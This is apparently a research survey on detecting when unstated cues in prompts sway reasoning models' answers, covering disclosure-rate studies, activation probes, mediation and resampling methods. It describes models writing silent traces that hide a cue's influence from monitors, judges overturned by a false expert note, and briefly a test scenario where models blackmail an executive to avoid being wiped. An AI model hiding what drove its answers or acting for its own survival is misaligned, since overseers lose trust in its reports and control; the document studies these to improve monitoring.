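# Detecting the influence of unstated cues on reasoning models from activations, mediation and resampling

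## How experiments show that a cue changed an answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought, or trace, before it gives its final answer. Developers and researchers read these traces to see how the model reached its answer and whether it did so in a way it should not have. This works only if the trace includes whatever influenced the answer, and often it does not. If the prompt includes a remark that favours one answer, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, the model may give that answer after writing a trace that supports it with other reasons and omits the remark. The remark is called a cue, the answer it favours is the cued answer, and a trace that omits the cue is a silent trace.

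A trace that doesn't mention the cue can't show a reader whether the cue influenced the answer, so researchers have looked for evidence elsewhere. Some examine the network's activations as it writes, or follow the causal path from the words of the cue to the answer. Others cut a trace short and have the model finish it many times. All of these methods need to be checked, nearly always against how the model's answers change when an experimenter adds or removes the cue.

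### One question, with and without a cue

The cue effect is the difference between how often a model gives the cued answer with the cue and without it. Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 times which planet takes longest to turn once on its axis: (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars or (D) Neptune. The correct answer is Venus. The experimenter then asks another 100 times, adding only "A professor thinks the answer is (B). What do you think?" to the prompt. If the model answers Venus 84 times, Mercury 12 times and one of the other two 4 times without the cue, and 44, 54 and 2 times with it, the cue effect is 0.54 − 0.12 = 0.42.

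Measuring this takes many runs because a model draws each next word at random from the likely ones, so two runs of the same prompt can end on different answers. The 95% margin of error around 0.42 is about ±0.12 with 100 runs on each side and about ±0.05 with 500.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran this experiment on three small open-weight models: Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B. For each model, they took 800 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. They picked one option per question as the target, whether or not it was correct, and attributed the suggestion of that option to a professor, a friend or a dog. Qwen and Gemma answered every version 500 times, and SmolLM3 answered every version 200 times. Suggestions attributed to a professor shifted answers the most, while those attributed to a dog or a friend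 had about the same effect as each other.

They measure the pull of a cue in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the cued answer. On that scale the average shift is about the same whether the model started out giving the cued answer 10% of the time or 90%. The other options lose ground roughly in proportion, so their ratios to one another hardly change. With Δ for the shift:

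P(answer, with cue) ∝ P(answer, without cue) × e^Δ for the cued answer, and × 1 for every other answer.

In the planets example, Δ is about 2.15, which multiplies the odds of Mercury by 8.6. This is close to the average shift under the dog's suggestion in Gemma (2.1) and Qwen (2.4). The same shift would raise an option that the model picks 1% of the time to only 8%, so a strong cue can still produce a small cue effect. The shift also varies a good deal between questions, but questions with a large shift under the dog's suggestion tend to have a large shift under the friend's too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the three models.

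A professor's opinion is evidence, so some movement towards it is reasonable. But Guo and colleagues also tried sources that offer no evidence. A predictor that is right 25% of the time on four-option questions carries no information, and Qwen and Gemma still moved towards its picks. They also moved towards the suggestion of "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", by 0.44 in log-odds on average. The study needed so many runs that it used only models of two to four billion parameters, and nobody yet knows whether the constant shift holds in much larger ones.

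Experimenters choose cues and questions so that little besides the cue could explain a changed answer. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models towards more faithful traces, plants cues to wrong answers on questions that the model gets right unaided. The questions are open-ended, so a model is unlikely to give the cued answer by chance. Cues to the right answer are harder to interpret, because a model that missed a question once may well get it right on a second attempt without help.

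Adding any sentence to a prompt might change the answer, whatever the sentence says. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Grounded but Not Immune*, which studied tool-using judges. These are language models that grade another AI system's work and can run code or query a database to verify it. The researchers added a false note to the judge's prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. They compared the majority verdict from three runs with the note to the majority from three runs without it, to separate the note's effect from ordinary variation between runs. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge otherwise got right. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as filler text of the same length, which suggests that the claim itself changed the verdicts.

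### Flipped, agreeing and resisting runs

One method compares a single cued run with a single uncued run of the same question. The cued run is flipped if it gives the cued answer and the uncued run does not, agreeing if both give the cued answer, and resisting if the cued run gives some other answer. Randomly pairing the 200 planet runs would yield about 48 flipped runs, 6 agreeing and 46 resisting. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) defines a flip the same way, also using one cued and one uncued run, which leaves some noise in the labels.

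Researchers then read the traces of the flipped runs for disclosure, meaning a statement that the cue influenced the answer. A silent trace on the planet question might cover sunrises, include the argument that a day on Mercury is longer than a day on Venus, and end in (B) without any mention of the professor. Another trace might include the professor's view and a statement that the model will work out the answer independently, yet still end in (B). This second trace mentions the cue but doesn't disclose any influence. The disclosure rate is the share of flipped runs whose traces disclose the cue's influence, and much of the disagreement between published figures comes from how strictly each study distinguishes disclosure from mention.

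### How often traces disclose the cue

Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young recounts, they added biasing features to prompts, such as suggested answers, and found that these changed models' answers on hard reasoning tasks, but the models didn't mention them in their written explanations. Those models predated reasoning models, which developers train to produce long traces. Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

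Later disclosure rates are mostly higher. Young put 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using the same six kinds of cue, always pointing to a wrong option. Excluding a cue that only reordered the options, he had 10,276 runs in which the answer flipped. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the models disclosed the cue in 69.7% of these, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Disclosure was only weakly related to model size but depended heavily on the kind of cue. Models disclosed an answer obtained through unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time.

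These percentages depend on the judge as much as on the model. Young also ran a looser check, which passed any trace containing telltale phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. For the professor cue, it passed 97.3% of flipped runs, compared with 53.9% under the stricter judge. So almost all of these traces mentioned the professor, but by the stricter judge's standard nearly half gave no sign that the answer rested on his opinion. DeepSeek-R1's score also differed between studies, at 74.8% in Young's and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young attributes the gap to his more explicit cues, a possible update to the model and a broader standard of acknowledgement, so it should not be read as progress.

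A person who sees only the final answer is much less likely to see the cue acknowledged. Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the answers that followed them. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, for views on questions with no right answer, such as a county-board vote on resettling refugees. The cue was the user's own leaning, which appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. It was either stated explicitly in a summary or left implicit in raw material, such as emails. They counted a run only if the same model had taken no firm stance without the cue. Between 43% and 58% of the cued answers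 followed the user's leaning, depending on how the cue was presented. They counted a trace as disclosing the cue's influence only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models disclosed the influence more often when the cue was explicit than when it was implicit, and more often when it came from the user than from a tool. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. This suggests that tests with a cue in the user's message overstate how often agents, which get much of their information through tools, disclose a cue's influence.

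A disclosure rate covers only the runs that followed the cue, so the overall rate of silent following is the share of runs that follow the cue multiplied by the share of those that fail to disclose it. Dhoot (2026), in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, measured these two shares separately in 11 models, using 60 questions that each model could mostly answer unaided. With a simple cue, the rate of silent following exceeded the rate at which the model picked the same option without the cue by 0.03 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.38 in GPT-5.5, with the other models in between. GPT-5.5 failed to disclose the cue most often but followed it only moderately often, whereas Gemini 3 Flash was the most likely to follow cues and had a middling disclosure rate. When decoding the cue required computation, such as a sum whose result gave the letter, silent following dropped almost to the level without a cue in every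 model. Dhoot notes that the models may have been unable to decode such a cue without writing out the steps.

The figure for GPT-5.5 also calls for caution because OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of its closed models' reasoning. Google does the same for its closed models, as does Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.8, which Dhoot also tested. A cue missing from the summary may have appeared in the raw trace. Disclosure rates for these models therefore describe what customers can read, and are not directly comparable with rates for open-weight models, whose raw traces anyone can inspect.

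### What the answers leave open

If the cue pushed no run away from Mercury, about 12 of the 54 cued runs that ended on Mercury would have ended there anyway, but the answers do not show which 12. The cue effect is measured over many runs, so it gives only a probability that the cue changed the answer in any single run. The cue may also have influenced runs without changing their answers. A model that would have reached Mercury by its own mistaken argument may have dropped that argument and taken the professor's word instead. In a run that resisted the cue, the cue may still have had some influence, but too little to decide the outcome.

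Because the answer comes last, it also doesn't show when the professor's remark had its effect. The remark could determine the answer before the model writes a word, change it at one late sentence about sunrises, or slightly influence every sentence along the way. All three would produce the same 54 out of 100.

Then there is the route. The rate of the cued answer is an average over all the traces the model might write:

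P(B | prompt) = Σ P(trace | prompt) × P(B | prompt, trace), summed over traces.

A cue can affect the answer indirectly, by changing which traces the model tends to write (for instance, by making arguments about sunrises more common), or directly, by changing the answer the model gives after the same trace. Paired prompts measure only the total effect. If the effect is indirect, a trace that omits the cue still led to the answer, and what it leaves out is why the model wrote that trace rather than another. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, similarly argue that omitting a cue may make a trace incomplete rather than false, since any trace compresses a large computation into prose. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the traces that failed the disclosure test passed other tests of faithfulness.

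A count of flipped verdicts does not distinguish between the ways a note can change a judge's answer. Brown and colleagues had another language model compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's work without the note. Some judges had stopped at the first sign that agreed with the note, and some had invented support for it. The two Claude judges investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then overrode it in favour of the expert in 67% and 75% of their harmful flips.

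### Activations, answer-token probabilities and AUC

Learning more about a single run requires looking beyond its answer, for example at the model's activations. These are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, unlike its weights, which training has fixed. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. At every token position the network keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer reads the list and adds its output to it, and this running total is the residual stream. In work on cues, "activations" mostly refers to the residual stream at a chosen layer and position.

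A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "this run flipped", from activations. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a typical method. It collects runs in which a model switched from a wrong answer to the right one when the prompt suggested it, and whose traces don't mention the suggestion. The model then reads the question and the finished trace without the suggestion. The probe takes the activations at the last position, layer by layer, compresses them to 50 numbers, and fits a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label.

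After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. When the next token should be the answer letter, the probabilities of A, B, C and D can be read directly, without sampling. These answer-token probabilities apply only to the trace that produced them. After a page of argument for Mercury, the probability of B may be 0.99, even though only 54% of all cued runs end on B. Guo and colleagues counted sampled answers instead of using these probabilities, so their shifts describe the whole distribution of traces.

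Detectors of cue use, whether probes or language models that read traces, usually produce a score. A common measure of how well that score separates cases is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna rate from 0 to 100 how far an answer was tailored to the user's leaning. Its ratings separated runs that followed the cue from runs that did not follow it or had no cue with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.73. Giving the model the trace as well as the answer raised the AUC by at most 0.02. AUC does not measure how many false alarms a detector would raise in use, which depends on the chosen threshold and on how rare positive cases are.

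Outsiders can run only the experiments that the developer's access allows. Resampling cuts a trace at a chosen sentence and has the model continue from there many times, so the experimenter must be able to insert text into the model's turn. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 among the models whose interfaces do not allow this. Reading or altering activations requires access to the model's weights.

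| Access | What it makes possible | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Paired prompts and the cue effect | Anyone who can query the model |
| Raw trace | Disclosure rates; monitors that read the full trace | Users of open-weight models; many closed models return a summary |
| Continuing from a partial trace | Resampling, including from a cued trace moved into the prompt without the cue | Users of open-weight models; several closed models block it |
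| Model weights | Probes on activations; tracing the cue's effect through the network | Users of open-weight models, and developers for their own closed ones |

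## The view that activations reveal cue use the trace omits

A trained model's weights are fixed, so a cue in the prompt can change the answer only by changing activations. This holds even when the effect passes through the trace, because the changed activations made the model write different words. So if a professor's remark in the prompt moved an answer from Venus to Mercury, the activations in that run differ from those in a run without it, whatever the trace contains. The trace preserves far less information than the activations, since the network reduces several thousand numbers to a single token at each step.

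It is less obvious that the difference is similar enough across questions for a classifier to learn it from some runs and recognise it in others. If it is, probes have a large practical advantage over paired prompts. A paired comparison takes at least one extra run, and often hundreds, and someone has to know what the cue is. If an agent has worked through fifty emails, any of them may have biased it, and there is no obvious version of its task without the cue. A trained probe needs only the activations from the run being checked, which the model computes anyway. Training the probe still takes paired runs to supply the labels.

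Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested whether probes could detect cue use in silent traces. An earlier workshop version, *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* (2025), tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the MMLU exam, and its probes predicted early in the trace whether the model would follow the cue. In the 2026 paper, the probes make this prediction before the first word of the trace. The paper also adds three other models and compares the probes with a trace monitor, a second language model that reads the trace and judges whether the cue drove the answer.

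### Collecting silent traces

The three models were Qwen-3-8B with its thinking mode on, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. Llama and Gemma are not reasoning models in the strict sense, and wrote out their steps because they were prompted to. The questions came from MMLU and three other multiple-choice sets: AQuA (algebra word problems), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

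Each model answered every question once without a cue and then once per option with a cue pointing to that option. Most questions therefore produced an agreeing run as well as flipped or resisting ones. Runs that switched to an uncued option were rare. ARC-Challenge supplied 1,000 questions and the other datasets 4,000 each, for about 180,000 cued prompts per model across three kinds of cue. Mirtaheri and Belkin reserved a fifth of the questions for testing.

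One cue was a sentence attributing a particular answer to an expert. Another was a ready-made reply. The conversation already included an assistant turn that gave the cued option, and the user then asked the model to explain its reasoning. The third was an XML tag that labelled one option as correct. The ready-made reply flipped the most answers and the tag the fewest. Models resisted the cues most often on the algebra problems and flipped much more often on the commonsense questions. Gemma, the smallest of the three models, flipped more often than the others.

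All runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. Each prompt therefore has only one outcome, so one pair of runs determines the label without sampling noise. But the label doesn't reflect how confident the model was in its original answer. A question counts as flipped whether the cue changed a confident answer or one the model was nearly undecided about.

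To exclude traces that mention the cue, Mirtaheri and Belkin discarded every trace that contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, check a subset, and found that the keywords had caught nearly all the traces that mentioned the cue. But they applied this filter only to the expert and tag cues. They kept every trace for the ready-made reply, so some of those may mention the cue.

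### How the Recursive Feature Machine works

The probe is a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a method that Belkin and others had developed. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) had already used it to detect concepts such as toxicity and hallucination in the activations of language models. An RFM predicts the label of a new run by comparing its activations with those of all the training runs, giving more weight to closer runs. During training, it learns which differences in activations should count as distance.

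The input is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. For prediction before the trace, this is the position from which the model will write its first token, and for detection after the trace it is the last token of the trace. Training then has four steps:

1. The probe measures how similar two runs are. If x and z are their activations, the similarity is K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L). The matrix M sets how much a difference in each direction counts, and L sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. At the start M is the identity matrix, so the distance is the ordinary straight-line one.
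2. Kernel ridge regression gives every training run a weight αᵢ, and the prediction for a new run z is the weighted sum of its similarities, f(z) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, z). The regression picks weights that bring f close to the labels, say 1 for flipped and 0 for agreeing. A penalty on complicated fits keeps it from chasing noise.
3. For each training run, the procedure computes the gradient of f, which is the direction in which a small change in the activations would raise the prediction fastest. It multiplies each gradient by its own transpose to get a matrix, and the average of these matrices becomes the new M: M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
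4. The procedure returns to the first step with the new M. Directions that had a strong effect on the predictions now count for more in the distance, and the others count for less.

Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten rounds. To recover which of the four or five options was cued, they trained one probe per option and compared the scores.

A simplified version of the planets question shows why an RFM might work better than a linear probe. Suppose there are only two options and the activations include two numbers: u, which is +1 if the model leans towards Venus without the cue and −1 if it leans towards Mercury, and v, which is +1 if the cue favours Venus and −1 if it favours Mercury. Among runs that end on the cued answer, the agreeing ones have uv = +1, because the cue matches the model's own leaning, and the flipped ones have uv = −1. No weighted sum of u and v separates these groups, so a linear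 probe could not reliably tell them apart. An RFM can learn the product uv. Its gradient is (v, u), and averaging over the four combinations gives a matrix M with equal weight on u and v and zero weight on everything else, such as the topic of the question.

A linear probe has the same gradient everywhere, so it can learn only one direction. Beaglehole and colleagues prefer the RFM because a concept may depend nonlinearly on several directions. But the network itself may compute the match between the cue and the leaning and store the result along a single direction, in which case a linear probe would be enough.

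The RFM's measured advantage over linear probes is uneven. When Beaglehole and colleagues detected hallucinated answers from a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression was right 92.8% of the time and the RFM 91.6%. When they applied what the probes had learned to a more general set of responses, the RFM scored 82.0%, linear regression 78.6% and logistic regression 71.0%. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that the RFM separated flipped from agreeing runs at least as well as linear probes in most combinations of model, question set and cue. Its gains were clearest before the trace. After the trace, it did better than linear probes for Qwen and Gemma but worse for Llama.

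### Recovering the cued option

In one task, Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to recover which option the cue had pointed to from activations at the last token of the trace. The probes were more than 86% accurate for Qwen and Gemma on every question set and with every kind of cue. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on MMLU and ARC-Challenge and 20% on the other two sets, which have five options per question. So the activations at the end of a trace still encode the expert's choice even when the trace never mentions the expert.

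Recovering the cued option from activations doesn't show that the model used the cue. In flipped and agreeing runs, the cued option is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that detected only the coming answer would get these runs right. In resisting runs, the model gives a different answer, but the probes still recovered the cued option accurately. They must therefore detect something about the cue beyond the coming answer, but they detect it even when the cue didn't change the answer. A detector that flagged every run where it could recover the cued option would flag most prompts that contained a cue.

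*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* makes the same distinction for probes in general, noting that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can decode from its activations. The paper therefore describes what its own probes find only as "linearly decodable". It treats steering (adding a vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way) as separate and weak evidence about causes. Mirtaheri and Belkin also leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features help cause the model to follow the cue.

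Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes at successive points along the trace. For Qwen on MMLU with the expert cue, probe accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the trace, fell nearly to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose again to 0.95 near the end. High accuracy at the start is expected, because the model has just processed the cue. They suggest that accuracy rises later because the model engages with the cued option again as it approaches its answer.

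This curve can be read in other ways. Each probe uses a single token position, but these models can draw on the activations stored for every earlier token, including the words of the cue, so the expert's choice stays available for the whole trace. The dip means only that the network doesn't keep a readable copy of that choice at a typical position in the middle, and the cue could still affect some of the words written there. Part of the rise at the end may come from the answer itself, since in flipped and agreeing runs the model is then about to give the cued option.

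Recovery at the end of Llama's traces was well above chance but clearly below that of the other two models. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that Llama may process cues through a different mechanism. If so, a method that works on one model family may need to be checked again on another, even when the models are similar in size.

### Telling flipped runs from agreeing runs after the trace

When a run ends on the cued answer, the important question is whether it would have ended there without the cue. For their main task, Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained probes to separate flipped runs from agreeing ones. They left out resisting runs, which anyone can identify by comparing the answer with the cue.

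Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the probes with a trace monitor based on GPT-5-nano. The monitor received everything a human reader could have: the full prompt including the cue, the trace, the final answer, and a note on how the experimenters had inserted the cue. They asked it to judge whether the model would probably have chosen a different answer without the cue and to give a score from 0 to 1, which they used to compute the monitor's AUC.

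The probe, which used last-layer activations from just before the final answer, had a higher AUC than the monitor for all three models, by a large margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. In one ARC-Challenge question, Qwen answered A unaided but switched to B when a tag marked B as correct. The trace contained an argument for B but didn't mention the tag. GPT-5-nano classified the answer as not driven by the tag, while the probe gave the run a score of 0.954.

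The monitor does poorly here because a silent trace from a flipped run and one from an agreeing run can contain much the same argument for the same option. It has to guess from the quality of the argument and the difficulty of the question. A stronger monitor than GPT-5-nano might guess better. GPT-5-nano also had no labelled examples, whereas the probe was trained on thousands from the model under test.

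The probe may also be detecting signs of a wrong answer rather than the cue's influence. If a model usually answers correctly without the cue, most of its agreeing runs end on right answers and most of its flipped runs end on wrong ones, so a probe could separate the two groups by detecting wrong answers. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process cues to the correct answer differently from misleading ones, and leave this for future work.

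Detection improved with depth in all three models, both before and after the trace. In Qwen, however, recovery of the cued option was best at layer 20, in the middle of the network. This fits with the idea that the two tasks rely on partly different information. On this reading, the cued option is readable midway through the network, and whether the cue changed the answer becomes clearer only in later layers.

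### Predicting a flip before the trace

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes on activations from just before the model wrote its first token. These probes separated flipped from agreeing runs with AUCs comparable to those of GPT-5-nano, which was given the whole trace.

An early probe can succeed by detecting whether the cued option matches the one the model already leans towards, as in the example with u and v. The model may have formed this leaning while processing the question, even if it has not settled on its answer.

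Using a probe for early warning is harder, because before the trace there is no answer to compare with the cue. Runs that resist the cue therefore can't be excluded, and the probe has to distinguish flips from all other runs. AUCs for this task ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across models, question sets and kinds of cue.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cued prompts lead to a flip, that the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for flips and for the other prompts, and that the developer accepts false alarms on 10% of those other prompts, or 80 in total. At the top of the AUC range, 0.82, the probe would catch about 100 of the 200 flips, and more than four in ten of its alarms would be false. With an AUC of 0.65, it would catch about 46 flips.

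Mirtaheri and Belkin propose using early probes as a filter that takes little compute. It could flag a run before the model rationalises the cued answer, giving the developer a chance to intervene. Given these error rates, rerunning flagged prompts without the suspected cue would be safer than blocking the runs outright.

All these results come from multiple-choice questions in which the experimenters inserted an explicit cue. Mirtaheri and Belkin call for tests on more general tasks and on subtler forms of bias. They also suggest using the detectors to intervene, for example by steering the model away from the direction a probe has learned and checking whether it follows cues less often without doing worse on other runs.

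### Linear probes on reasoning models

An informal online write-up, *Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal*, tried simpler probes on a larger model. Its author warns that it was extremely rushed and still contains overstatements by Claude, so its figures warrant more caution than a finished paper's. The experiment reused the traces from Young's study for two open-weight reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. The author ran the finished traces back through each model, recorded the activations, and trained logistic regressions to predict whether the cue had changed the answer.

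For the 32B model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the probes reached an AUC of 0.95 after the trace and 0.85 before it. For the 7B model on MMLU, the best AUC was 0.87. The AUCs after the trace are not comparable with Mirtaheri and Belkin's because the negative cases here included resisting runs. In those runs the final answer differs from the cued option, so a probe could score well by detecting this mismatch, which anyone who knew the cue could see from the answer.

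The write-up is more informative where it breaks the results down by disclosure. It compares the probe on the 32B model with two language models, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen 3.6 Plus, which read the trace without being told whether the answer had changed. The table gives the approximate share of runs that each classified correctly:

| Detector | Cue did not change the answer | Cue changed it, trace discloses this | Cue changed it, trace does not disclose this |
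|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63% | 93% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen 3.6 Plus caught every kind of influence because it flagged nearly everything, including three quarters of the runs that the cue had not changed. Haiku is a fairer comparison because its false positive rate was about the same as the probe's. The probe caught 88% of the undisclosed cases, while Haiku caught 25%. This gap would be expected if activations contain information about the cue's influence that the trace omits.

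However, some of the write-up's figures are inconsistent. It reports an overall accuracy of about 87% for the probe and about 75% for Haiku, but weighting the table's rows by group size gives about 77% and 59%. The probe is more accurate either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

On the 7B model, the probe was no more accurate than Haiku, at about 83% against 85%. The 7B model's traces disclosed the cue's influence in 76.4% of the runs where the cue had changed the answer, compared with 53.2% for the 32B model on GPQA, so they gave a reader more evidence. The author suggests that larger models may write less revealing traces while their activations become more informative, but two models tested on different questions are too few to support a trend.

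The author also trained a probe to predict disclosure, using only runs in which the cue had changed the answer. Its AUC after the trace was 0.89. The influence probe's direction predicted disclosure much less well, with an AUC of 0.60. In this model, the activations seem to encode whether the cue changed the answer largely separately from whether the trace discloses it. That would explain how a probe can detect influence about as well in undisclosed cases as in disclosed ones.

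Researchers can also apply probes to individual sentences within a trace. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) used more than 200,000 alternative continuations of traces from four reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to identify the sentences that commit a model to a user's incorrect suggestion. Linear probes detected these sentences reliably. Labels based on many continuations depend less on chance than a label based on one cued and one uncued run, and they locate the cue's influence at a particular point in the trace.

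## The view that the cue biases the trace a little at each step

Duszenko and colleagues continued traces many times to label sentences for a probe. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) use the continuations to measure each sentence's influence directly. A trace is only one of many the model might have written, so reading it won't show how much any sentence mattered. The experimenter has to resample from each point in the trace. Macar and colleagues did this with cued traces and concluded that a cue makes many sentences slightly more favourable to the cued answer, that these small effects add up, and that the cue seldom redirects a trace at a single point.

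### How much one sentence matters

The method comes from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same group. They wanted to know which sentences of a trace most affect the final answer. They chose sentences as the unit because a sentence often coincides with a step of reasoning. There are also 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, according to a forum post on the paper.

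Bogdan and colleagues found that interrupting the model after a sentence and making it answer at once fails to detect sentences whose effect comes through later work. In one trace the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first leaned towards 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Accuracy jumped at sentence 13 when the model was allowed to finish its reasoning, but not when it was forced to answer immediately, since it had not yet done the conversion.

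To measure a sentence Sᵢ by resampling, they proceed as follows:

1. Keep the trace up to and including Sᵢ, let the model continue 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Cut the trace just before Sᵢ and continue another 100 times, so that the model writes some new sentence Tᵢ in its place.
3. Discard the continuations in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ. A separate model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if the similarity of their lists is below the median, which was 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1.
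4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

With A for the answer when Sᵢ stays and A′ for the answer when a different sentence replaces it:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a)), which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose a trace on the planets question contains the sentence "From one sunrise to the next, Mercury takes 176 Earth days", which is true but is about sunrises rather than rotation. With this sentence, the model ends on Mercury 70% of the time and Venus 30%. With a different sentence, it ends on Mercury 40% of the time and Venus 60%. The importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.19. The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show which answer gained. For work on cues, the plain difference in percentages, here 30 points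 towards Mercury, is often more useful.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the measure to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard maths problems, with one right and one wrong trace for each. Sentences that planned or backtracked mattered more than calculations, although calculations had ranked highest under forced answers. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a similar pattern. The estimates get noisy where the context largely determines the next sentence, because nearly every replacement repeats the original and very few continuations survive the third step.

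### Sentences that the model writes again

The model can also reintroduce a deleted idea. If the experimenter removes the sentence about sunrises, the model may mention sunrises again three sentences later, and the answers hardly change. The sentence then looks unimportant even if its content decides the outcome.

Macar and colleagues deal with this by measuring resilience, the number of removals it takes before an idea stays away. They cut the trace at the sentence, resample, and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they cut again at that point and repeat. They then recompute importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears anywhere:

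importance⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Macar and colleagues tried this on a well-known test scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and their traces include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." The researchers took 20 blackmail traces from each of four models and continued them 100 times from every sentence. The sentences about survival stopped reappearing after roughly one to four removals, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed the plan were harder to remove and had more effect. The simpler measure had given all kinds of sentence about the same scores.

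So a model may state a reason that has very little effect, just as it may leave out a cue that has a large one. Macar and colleagues call the survival result a null finding, but they don't rule out that self-preservation plays some part inside the network independently of those sentences.

They did not measure resilience in cued traces, though it would be useful there. As long as the cue stays in the prompt, it keeps making arguments for the cued answer more likely, so a removed argument may well return. For cues, they instead removed the cue and kept the argument.

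### Moving a silent trace into the prompt without the cue

The approach is transplant resampling: the experimenter moves the opening of a cued trace into the prompt without the cue, and the model continues from there. Macar and colleagues carried it out in five steps:

1. They put MMLU questions to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 100 times with a remark that a professor favours a particular wrong option and 100 times without it.
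2. They kept 40 questions on which the cue effect was more than 10 percentage points.
3. For each question they picked out by hand one silent trace that ended on the cued answer.
4. They cut that trace after its first sentence, after its second, and so on to the end.
5. They placed each of these openings after the question without the professor's remark, as if the model had just written it, and sampled 100 continuations.

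This makes the cue active for the first part of a trace and inactive for the rest, which is a form of causal mediation analysis. If the cue had led the model to make arguments it would otherwise reject, the continuations would backtrack, and the cued answer would stay about as rare as it was without the cue. If the cue acted only at the end, by overriding a balanced trace, the cued answer would stay rare until the last few sentences.

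The model gave the cued answer more often as the researchers transplanted more of the trace. The rate usually rose gradually, with no spike at any one sentence. The paper shows this as curves and gives no average. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an undated write-up on a personal website, reports that on average across 28 of the questions, the model gave the cued answer 30% of the time with none of the trace transplanted and 99% of the time with all of it. The write-up also reports that the source data contains duplicates, with 47 entries covering only 38 different questions, so the 40 cases may not all be independent.

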